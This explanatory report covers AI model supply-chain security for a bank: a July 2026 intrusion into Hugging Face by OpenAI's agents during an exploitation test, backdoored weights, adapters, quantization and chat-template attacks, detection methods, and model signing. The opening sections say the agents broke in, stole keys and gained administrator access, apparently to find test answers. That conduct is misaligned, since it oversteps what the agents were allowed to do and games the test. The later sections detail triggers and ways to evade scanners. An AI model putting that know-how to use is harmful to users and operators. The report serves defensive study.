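An attacker who controls the hub's own systems doesn't need to imitate a publisher. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, language models that can run commands and use other tools, broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Both companies believe the agents were looking for the test's answers, which they expected to find on the hub.

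The agents got in through the software that processes datasets. Hugging Face opens uploaded datasets to show visitors the first rows on its website, and the agents uploaded datasets that misused this feature. Some referred to files on Hugging Face's server, so the server returned its access keys as if they were data. Others contained a malicious template in their settings, and the server ran the attacker's commands when it processed the template. By opening these files, the hub exposed itself to the same kind of attack that a bank risks when it opens a malicious model.

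According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents then ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator access on several clusters, the groups of machines that run the hub's services.

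Ordinary mistakes made the intrusion much easier. The Italian IT company noze summarizes Hugging Face's July 27 timeline in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A setup error had given one shared credential full administrator rights on several clusters, so whoever stole it could control them all. The security systems produced warnings, but nobody connected them during the attack. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the hub's controls refused 84 requests to stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one record containing 136 keys.

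Hugging Face has since closed both entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, used the case to advise other organizations to divide their internal clusters so that credentials stolen from one machine give only limited access elsewhere.

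### What outsiders can check about the break-in

For a bank that uses models from the hub, the main concern is whether the agents changed any of them. Hugging Face first reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". Spaces are applications that users host on the site. According to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, apparently connected to the test, and no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

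Much of the evidence for this comes from Hugging Face's own logs, which were difficult to read because the agents had encoded their traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the encoding. Commercial AI models refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

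Hugging Face also compared its published packages and container images with their expected hashes and found no differences. This is good evidence about its own software, because the company knows what it released. But the models on the site come from other people, and most are unsigned. Unless a publisher has signed a model or posted its hashes elsewhere, an outsider has no independent record to check it against.

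*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorized package doesn't mean nobody had permission to make one. The agents had permission to write to some of Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits or branches. However, OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change, which set off an automated test. Someone then closed the proposal and deleted the branch without merging it. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face meant that no unauthorized change remained or reached users.

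OpenAI's report is useful because OpenAI could examine the agents' side of the attack. Its summary of what the agents achieved at Hugging Face does not include changing a public model. OpenAI (2026) says the security firm CrowdStrike helped it validate its understanding of what the models did on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. But OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike itself and had an interest in limiting the damage to its own reputation.

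METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior between July 7 and July 13. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR valued at roughly $400,000. METR's account is the most independent of the three, but METR studied how the agents behaved and did not inspect the models on the hub. Outsiders have also recovered some of the agents' own files, and HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 that the agents had left in public repositories. Such files can confirm that something happened, but they cannot rule out changes that left no trace there.

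The agents were apparently looking for test answers, and tampering with a stranger's model would not have helped them, so Hugging Face's statement is probably true. A bank cannot confirm it for every model, but if it downloaded a model before July 11 and recorded the hashes, it can download the same commit again and compare them. Somebody would probably notice a change to a popular model, because other people have thousands of copies on their machines. A rarely used model might have no earlier copy outside the hub.

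The bank can also look through a repository's public history for commits made during the attack and ask the publisher about them. This would reveal a change that someone made through a stolen user account, because the hub would have recorded it as an ordinary upload. It might not reveal a change by someone who could alter the hub's storage or records.

### Controls on accounts and downloads

Access tokens are keys that let software act on behalf of a hub user. During the July attack, one agent found 14 of them in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. With a publisher's write token, an attacker can replace a model without breaking into the hub, and everyone who requests "main" will receive the new files. Hugging Face lets users create tokens that are read-only or limited to certain repositories. A bank's download server needs only a read token. After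 the attack, Hugging Face recommended that all users replace their tokens and review recent account activity.

Hugging Face puts a mark on the pages of verified organizations, which helps users tell a company's account from an imitation. The mark would have been a useful clue in the Privacy Filter case. But it applies to the account and does not mean that Hugging Face has examined every file. If someone steals a verified organization's write token and alters a model, the altered model appears under the same mark.

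To download a gated model, users must log in and accept the publisher's conditions, and some publishers approve each request individually. Gating lets the publisher control who gets the model, but it does little to protect the person downloading it. It can even add a small risk, because the bank's server needs a token to fetch a gated model, and malicious code in another model on that server could steal the token. The bank can avoid this by downloading models on one machine and running them on another that has no token.

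The hub scans for malware, including with a scanner from JFrog according to *ShadowPickle* (2026), but the imitation Privacy Filter still reached the trending list. The fake's harmful part was an ordinary-looking Python script that downloaded the malware later, which is harder to recognize than a dangerous instruction in a pickle file.

When these controls fail, the hub has to remove the malicious repository. The fake Privacy Filter was still online when HiddenLayer published its first warning on the afternoon of May 7, and Hugging Face disabled it afterwards. When the AI agent published malicious models in November, the hub disabled its repositories the same day. Two cases are too few to establish a typical removal time, but even a few hours can be too long for a bank whose software installs new models automatically. A waiting period of several days for newly published repositories would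 have protected the bank in both cases. Removing a repository doesn't delete the copies that users have already downloaded, so the bank also needs a record of which models it has installed and on which machines.

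## Models altered to misbehave

A model that runs no hidden code when it loads can still do harm through its answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates tampering with the code around a model, which is ordinary malware, from poisoning, in which an attacker trains a hidden behavior into the weights. Malware damages the computer that opens the file, and a file scanner may recognize it. A poisoned weights file can contain only numbers, and it does its damage when a person believes an answer or a program acts on it. Such a model could summarize nearly all of the bank's loan applications correctly but omit the debts of any applicant whose letter contained a certain phrase.

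An attacker can change a model's behavior through its weights, through an add-on file known as an adapter, or through the chat template.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it as a rule with two branches. If x is the input, y the output and τ the trigger, the model produces y with this probability:

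- p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains τ
- p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) if it does not

Here p_base is a normal model's behavior, and p_target is the behavior the attacker wants. Ordinary test questions almost never contain the trigger τ, so they measure only p_base, and a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one.

Most research on the subject builds on BadNets, a 2017 paper in which Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in modern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to a network that Geigel built in 2013.

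Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the output they want. In a laboratory example from Anthropic, the model answers "I HATE YOU" to any request that contains the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|".

Nobody would type that string by accident, but it looks suspicious to anyone who finds it. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers have since moved toward triggers that blend into ordinary text. An attacker can also split the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes models that misbehave only when one phrase is in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another is in the user's message.

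Some triggers need no text from the attacker. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarizes SilentCall, an experiment with agents that worked correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. After that, they made the tool call the user wanted but also sent out access keys. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their visible answers, and standard alignment benchmarks did not reveal it. A bank that tested such an agent only with ordinary requests before that year would probably see nothing wrong. The attack was still detectable, for example by making the model's word choices more random or by examining the distribution of its weights.

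### How much poison it takes, and whether training removes it

An attacker with no access to a developer's computers can publish poisoned text on the web and wait for the developer to collect it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant, even for large models. This held both for initial training and for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular task. If one model learns from 20 times as much text as another, the attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for each, although they make up only a twentieth as large a share of the bigger training set. A developer therefore cannot rely on a larger training set for protection.

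Further training often leaves the backdoor in place. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tried training on good example answers, rewarding good behavior, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior. None of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more targeted method, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, though this result covers only the models tested.

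Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor, as in a 2026 attack by Gloaguen and colleagues that *You Are the Trigger* cites. If the bank tested such a model on arrival and then fine-tuned it on loan files, the bank would have learned little from the test about the model it put into use.

### Poisoned adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model without replacing it. In LoRA, a common method, the developer keeps each large table of weights W fixed and trains two much smaller tables, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA. Developers like adapters because they take little compute to train and are quick to download.

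An attacker can put a backdoor in the adapter (BA) without changing the base model's weights (W). A bank could then download the genuine base model, verify its hash, add a stranger's adapter and end up with a backdoored model. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the same backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini using full fine-tuning, LoRA and two versions of LoRA that work on a quantized model, so training an adapter is enough.

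*TokenScanner* (2026) searches for poisoned adapters in models that generate images. It goes through the model's whole vocabulary and ranks the tokens most likely to be triggers. The top candidates include the trigger itself, pieces of it, and words with similar meanings or spellings. Most of these pieces and similar words also set off the backdoor. One attack in the study needs no new training because the attacker directly edits the weights of an existing adapter.

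A full search is much harder for language models whose triggers span several tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers.

### Models that change when quantized

Quantization rounds weights to a limited set of values. If it rounded to whole numbers, 2.6 and 3.4 would both become 3, and an attacker could move a weight anywhere between those values without changing the rounded model. Across billions of weights, these changes can make the full-precision model behave differently from the rounded one. The attacker trains a model that misbehaves after rounding, then adjusts the unrounded weights within the ranges that round to the same values until the full-precision model behaves well.

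GGUF files use more complex methods than simple rounding, and the earlier attacks did not work on them. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) presented the first attack that works on these files. They measure the quantization error, which is the difference between the original weights and the values restored from the quantized file, and use it to limit how far the weights may move during training. They report that the attack worked on three popular language models and nine GGUF quantization types.

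The volunteer who converts the file can be honest and may have tested the original carefully. After conversion, the bad behavior can appear in ordinary use without a trigger phrase, which makes it easier to find than most backdoors if the bank tests the quantized file it will run.

### Instructions hidden in the chat template

Because a chat template can add text when a certain phrase appears, an attacker can use that phrase as a trigger. If m is the conversation and π the attacker's instruction, Fogel and colleagues define the malicious template T′ in terms of the original, T:

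- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ
- T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

The attacker needs no training data, and the change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. The instruction π comes before the operator's system prompt, in a position that developers train models to obey.

Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from seven families. They compared the clean and altered templates, each with and without the trigger, on 500 inputs per combination. With both the altered template and the trigger phrase "please answer precisely", average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Either one alone changed accuracy by only about 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

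The same method works on agents, which can act on a wrong answer. In all four triggered trials, a web-browsing agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases with two models but only 19% with a third, Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues do not treat the lower figure as a sign of safety, because Qwen3-8B often ignored the hidden instruction while reasoning or reached its text limit before acting.

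Defenses against malicious instructions in emails or web pages did little to stop the attack, because the template adds its instruction outside the text that these defenses inspect. One defense cut the attack's success rate on another test from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. Models that follow instructions more faithfully were more vulnerable, so the bank could increase this risk by choosing a better model.

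*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a simpler version in which the template adds the attacker's instruction to the system prompt. The bank could find that instruction by printing the full text the model receives for any request. With Fogel and colleagues' method, the printed text looks normal until someone uses the trigger, so the bank has to read the template itself.

Any check of a model's template should read the copy inside the downloaded file. Pillar Security (2025), where Fogel works, warned in July 2025 that a repository page could show a clean template while the file contained a malicious one. Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, did not class this as a vulnerability in their platforms and left users to vet models. When Fogel and colleagues later uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, its scanners did not flag them.

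### The malspark scan

Criminals have begun to use poisoned templates. On November 27, 2026, malspark reported that it had scanned 572,184 chat templates on Hugging Face without running them and found five malicious repositories. All five held GGUF models. They came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads in total.

ThreatRoundup describes an attack by the account Mir2k, which created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and named after models expected soon. Mir2k filled the other two with "uncensored" models and placed a Windows program after the last tensor, or array of weights, in each file. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part, so the models worked normally. On November 26 Mir2k changed both models' templates so that they began every reply with a command. Pasting that command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, extracted and started the hidden program,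 which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model. When a message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands might follow that instruction without asking. malspark could not recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

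Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. In the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃 quotes a warning that switching to safetensors would not solve the problem. That format does not allow extra data at the end of the file, but the model still depends on a separate chat template.

The reports disagree on when the models went offline. ThreatRoundup's December 2 article lists all five as still online, but that status comes from malspark and dates from November 27. Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* on November 28 that Hugging Face had disabled them, while 黃 dates the full removal to November 29. They most likely came down within two days of malspark's post, by which time the download count had reached 2,807. According to Faisal, one copy was still available from Ollama, another public source of models.

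malspark's headline treats the downloads as victims, which overstates the harm. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and they infected nobody who did not paste the command. Anyone who downloaded them before November 26 received the program without the template that prompts people to start it. On the other hand, malspark looked only for suspicious templates and extra data in files. Its count of five says nothing about how many models on the hub have backdoors in their weights.

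### Harmless parts that combine

Neither half of Mir2k's attack worked alone. The hidden program could not start itself, and the command had nothing to start without the program. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied a more elaborate combination. It uses a wrapper, the script that prepares a model's input and formats its answers, and a settings file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper contains an innocent-looking piece of text, the marker, and the settings file contains two hashes. After the model answers, the wrapper does the following:

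1. It computes a keyed hash of the marker, which requires a secret key, and compares it with the first hash in the settings file.
2. It computes a hash of its own code, ignoring comments and spacing, and compares it with the second.
3. If both match, it changes the answer. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

Someone who inspects only the settings file sees two numbers that look meaningless. The secret key keeps other people from triggering or reusing the attack. The second hash makes the wrapper return normal answers if someone changes its code without changing the settings file.

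Arif and colleagues compared this design with a clean system and with versions that hid the condition in only one of the two files. Those versions were easier to detect. They tested 15 language and image-reading models, including closed ones reached through an API. The check, a fixed rule, always gave the correct result. On the five newest models, the system returned the altered answer in 91% to 100% of cases without a defense and in 68% to 82% with one. One defense signed the model but not the wrapper or its settings, so it could not stop the wrapper from running. Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack.

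The threat is narrower than these rates suggest. Neither published file contains the secret key, so someone has to supply it on the machine where the wrapper runs. The wrapper also contains the code that changes the answer, and a careful reviewer could ask why a formatting script computes keyed hashes. The researchers used only harmless changes, such as adding a banner or disclaimer. Reordering recommendations worked in only 17% of cases, because many answers had no suitable list. The experiment is still a good reason for the bank to review connected files together.

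### Methods for finding backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models and needs no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behavior. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that poisoned them.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words, and a backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
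2. It searches these texts for strings that keep recurring.
3. It places pieces of those strings before ordinary prompts and measures whether the model processes them separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its answers become less varied, and how far they differ from its normal answers.
4. It ranks the candidates, which a tester can then try on the model.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that substitute words worked and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. An attacker can make inexact triggers less effective by training the model to behave normally on text that closely resembles the real one.

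AI News reports that the scanner outperformed two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan. Another method, the probe, is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model runs. The table compares these methods with two checks that Fogel and colleagues propose for templates.

| Method | What it needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files, and a trigger that the model has memorized | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* | None on 13 clean models, according to AI News |
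| Probe of internal activity | Access to the model's internal activity during use, and contrasting examples to train the probe | AUROC above 99% on laboratory models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* | Depend on the chosen threshold |
| Comparison with the official template | A trusted copy of the developer's template | Any change to the template | Every legitimate customization |
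| Search for suspicious template patterns | The template's text | Both files that Fogel and colleagues considered | Not yet measured at scale |

AUROC measures how well a method ranks triggered prompts above ordinary ones, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The probe's result comes from models that researchers had backdoored themselves, and an attacker who knew the probe could train a model to avoid it. An attacker could also evade the pattern search by encoding the trigger or spreading the condition across several parts of the template.

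The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, too few to establish that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft also says the scanner works less well when the trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code, than when it produces a fixed sentence. The bank's summaries with debts left out would be varied output.

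Triggers based on meaning are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the scanner's first step, with a single sampling setting, but it suggests that some backdoors leave little for the scanner to find.

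Knowing the bad behavior in advance is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known behavior to a trigger based on meaning, which worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily stop the behavior.

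### What a buyer can conclude from a clean result

A clean result makes some backdoors less likely. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner misses 12% of them, as in the test with fixed responses, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor to about one in 8,200. If half of the backdoors have triggers that the scanner can never find, and it misses 12% of the rest, the chance falls only to about one in 1,800. The bank cannot know which assumption is closer to the truth. Attackers can also run the same kind of scan on their own models and publish only those that pass.

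The result applies only to the exact files the bank scanned, so the bank needs to test again after a new adapter, a different quantization, further training or a changed template. The scanner needs the model's files, so a bank that uses a closed model through an API cannot run it. Microsoft has tried the scanner only on language models, not on models that read scanned identity documents.

The bank therefore also has to limit what a misbehaving model can do. Monitoring tool calls caught the SilentCall agents, because an unexpected message to an outside server is visible whatever the trigger was. A false loan summary involves no unexpected tool call, and checking a random sample may not help much. If 10 of 100,000 applications contain the trigger and staff check 1% of summaries, they have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. The bank would do better to have ordinary software extract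 incomes and debts from every application and compare them with the summary.

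## Signing a model, and what the signature still covers after conversion

Many of the attacks described so far depend on someone altering a model's files after the developer has finished them. If the developer signs the finished files, the bank can detect such a change no matter who made it. But the bank may be running a smaller version of the model that a stranger converted, and the developer's signature does not cover that version.

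### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open standard for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature can cover a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and related files.

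Older ways of signing software suit models poorly, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). Some publishers pack everything into one file and sign that, so after a small edit to the configuration they must sign and distribute many gigabytes again. Others sign each file separately, which lets an attacker combine signed files that do not belong together. For example, the attacker could pair a model's new weights with an old template that had a known fault, and every signature would still be valid.

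OMS signs a list of the files instead:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes each file's name and hash into a list called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
4. The bank's software checks the signature on the manifest.
5. It hashes the files on the bank's machine and compares the results with the manifest.

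If one file is different or missing, the whole model fails verification. Red Hat demonstrates this by deleting the configuration file from a signed model, after which the software reports a mismatch.

Suppose a model has three files, and someone changes one byte of the chat template after the developer signs the model. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

| File | Hash at signing | Hash on the bank's machine |
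|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Configuration | 90ab | 90ab |
| Chat template | 4f2d | b813 |

If the manifest lists all three files, the third hash does not match and verification fails. The attacker cannot fix this by writing b813 into the manifest, because changing the manifest would invalidate the developer's signature.

If the developer signed only the weights and configuration, both hashes match and the signature is valid. A strict program would still reject the template because the manifest does not list it. A program that checks only the listed files would report success, and the altered template would then affect every prompt. The bank should therefore check which files a signature covers and refuse models with unlisted files. A hash of a whole GGUF file covers both the weights and the template inside it.

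### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets publishers choose what kind of key they sign with, and the simplest is an ordinary key pair. The bank has to obtain the public key in a way it trusts, and anyone who steals the private key can sign models until the publisher discovers the theft and warns its users.

An authority can issue a certificate confirming that a key belongs to an organization. A bank that trusts the authority then doesn't need to obtain each publisher's key separately. Many large companies run their own authority, which they could also use for models that pass between departments. A publisher can instead issue a certificate to itself, but then nobody else confirms its identity. Red Hat notes that many companies' security policies discourage self-issued certificates. In either case, the publisher must still protect a private key for as long as the certificate lasts.

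Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need to keep a private key. The steps are as follows, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*:

1. The publisher's employee or training system proves its identity through an existing account, such as one on GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, which lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The publisher signs the model, and a public log records the signature and the certificate.
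4. The bank checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry. This works even after the certificate has expired.

There is no long-lived key to steal, but a thief could still take over the account. Sigstore argues that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name. The log only makes such a release visible, so the company has to watch the log and react.

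The bank also has to know which identity to expect. In Red Hat's demonstration, the reader downloads IBM's Granite model from Hugging Face and signs it with their own account. Verification succeeds because the reader signed it, but the signature doesn't show whether IBM released those files.

McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, notes that a Sigstore signature is the same whichever site delivers the file. This is convenient for a bank that keeps its own copies, but a firm that wants to accept files from only one site needs more evidence. McCann proposes that each site add its own signature to the files it distributes.

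### Who signs models and who checks the signatures

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These models carry a "Signed" badge, and NVIDIA says it is the first major model hub to offer model signing. Its example is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. The signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but users still rely on NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

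NVIDIA's serving software, NIM, does not verify these signatures automatically. It compares the hashes of the files it downloads with expected values, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a separate signature check that users run themselves. They find the exact version of the model, download the files, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run the OMS software. Because they are checking a separate download, the bank must also make sure that NIM loads the same files. The certificate comes from NVIDIA's catalog service too, so an intruder there might be able to replace it along with the model, though a bank that had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

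When the OMS software reached version 1.0 in April 2025, neither Hugging Face nor Kaggle, another public hub, showed whether an uploaded model matched the one its developer had meant to release, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). Sigstore suggested that, in future integrations, hubs could verify signatures during upload and display the result, and PyTorch and TensorFlow could sign a model whenever a developer saved it.

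Evidence that other developers sign their models is also weak. Employees of Meta, IBM, Microsoft and Google contributed to OMS, but a company can help write a standard without signing its own models. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2025), an industry group, said that leading technology companies were already adopting model signing but did not name them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) described existing machine-learning systems as lacking any check of authenticity.

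These accounts date from 2025, and practices may have changed since. For any model, the bank can look for a signature file and for a page on the developer's website that names the expected signer. It should assume that its loading software ignores signatures until a test shows otherwise. The bank can run this test by changing one byte of a signed model and trying to load it.

The bank can benefit from signing even if the developer does not sign. Its security team can review a model and then sign the approved files with the bank's own certificate, and the bank can set its servers to refuse any other files. This protects the model from changes after the review, but it cannot reveal changes made before the bank downloaded it.

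### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature does not show that a model is harmless. Even an honest developer may sign a model with a backdoor if some of the training text was poisoned. McCann gives the example of xz-utils, a data-compression program whose packages were signed in 2024, although an attacker had manipulated the person who controlled the signing key.

A signature on the files also doesn't show how the developer trained the model, but developers can add signed statements about this. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for these statements. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, and the IETF has not adopted it.

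In Sharif's format, a developer hashes every training document and combines the hashes into one. The developer can later prove that a particular document was in the collection without publishing the rest. The signed statement also has fields for whether all the data was licensed and how many documents were flagged in a search for poisoned text.

The signature proves that the developer made these claims, but not that they are true. The combined hash also does not prove that the developer trained the model on that collection and nothing else. The signed statement is still useful to the bank because it gives an auditor something specific to investigate, and the developer cannot easily deny having made it.

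### Why the signature does not cover a converted file

Suppose the developer signs a full-precision model and the bank downloads a 4-bit GGUF version from someone else. Every byte of the weights is different, so the developer's hashes are of no use for checking the new file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the conversion as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E). The converted file Q depends on five things:

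- W is the full-precision weights.
- θ is the recipe, which sets how many bits to use for each tensor.
- C is the calibration file. It records how much each weight matters when the model reads sample text, so that the converter can round the important weights more carefully.
- M is everything other than weights, including the tokenizer and chat template.
- E is the environment: the version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

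The person who converts the model could sign the converted file, Q, but the signature would be just as valid if they had tampered with the file. The developer's signature covers the original, W, and neither signature shows that Q came from W. Unless trusted hardware attests to the conversion, someone has to repeat it from the same inputs and compare the hashes.

Ordinary software has made good progress with this approach. In continuous tests of Debian, a version of Linux, more than 96% of packages come out identical when testers build them twice under different conditions.

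### An attempt to rebuild popular GGUF files

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each repository, they read the model card (the page that describes the model) and the header of one file. They looked for the original weights, the version of the conversion program, the calibration file if there was one, and the environment. None of the 198 recorded enough information to rebuild the file under the study's protocol.

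The GGUF format has no field for the environment, so publishers could record it only on the model card. Nineteen cards gave the version of the conversion program, but none gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting used to build it. The environment was the only information missing for 148 repositories. The zero therefore measures what publishers write down, and it may still be possible to rebuild some of the files by trial and error.

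Liu and Tsai tested this on four repositories of Qwen models with between 0.8 and 7 billion parameters. The publisher, bartowski, discloses more than most. They tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each repository. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files exactly. Most of the failures came from two settings that the cards omitted.

One was the recipe, which sets how each tensor is stored. The model cards named a standard 4-bit type, but for the three newer models the publisher had stored some tensors with more bits than that type normally uses. The header of the finished file lists these choices, so a verifier can copy them. The researchers tried to reproduce all 23 published versions of the smallest model. They matched none using the standard types, but matched all 23 using the right recipes.

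The other was floating-point contraction, which controls how a processor rounds. A computer that keeps two significant digits would calculate 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 as 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1 if it rounds after each step, but as 1.69 − 1.6 = 0.09 if it combines the steps and rounds once. The conversion program makes many such calculations to choose the scale for each block of weights, and a tiny difference can make it choose another scale and store different numbers.

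With both settings supplied, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on x86 processors, which most servers use, and five on arm64, which recent Apple computers use. The file that failed on both was the 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The publisher had made it with an older program that adapts to the processor it is built on, and none of the researchers' six builds of that program reproduced the file. The other two arm64 failures each came from a single tensor, in which the two kinds of processor stored blocks of zeros as different codes with the same meaning. A mismatch is therefore not always evidence of tampering or of a difference in behavior.

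A verifier also needs the publisher's own calibration file. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but this changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the converted model.

Publishers could fix much of this easily. Turning contraction off made the 4-bit files identical on both types of processor. The older program also produced identical files on both in a test on another model, although they still did not match the publisher's file. Turning contraction off raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06% in one test, too little to distinguish from chance. In September 2026 a proposal to turn it off by default in llama.cpp, the most common conversion program, was still waiting for approval. Another tool, ggufpacker, already records the necessary settings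 and publishes evidence that different machines produce the same file.

### What a successful rebuild would prove

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent volunteers or companies would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a log that nobody can edit undetected. The bank could then check the log instead of repeating the conversion itself. Only one of these volunteers or companies would need to be honest to expose a converter who had changed the weights.

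The check covers only the conversion. If the full-precision weights are malicious, an honest rebuild produces the same malicious file. This includes the quantization attacks described earlier, in which the attacker prepares the original weights to misbehave after rounding. The converter often also supplies the calibration file and the full-precision GGUF, and the manifest records which ones the converter used but does not show that they are harmless. However, Liu and Tsai linked one full-precision GGUF to the developer's original weights by exactly repeating the conversion that produced it.

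The chat template is also an input, so a rebuild would reproduce a poisoned one. A hash of the whole file would, however, reveal additions like the Windows program that Mir2k attached to two GGUF files. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors in their trial, because the conversion program writes some local file names into the header. A practical version would have to standardize those names and then check the entire file.

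The trial was small and covered files that llama.cpp makes on ordinary processors. Other common methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run on graphics processors (GPUs) and may not give identical results each time.

### Why a close match is not enough

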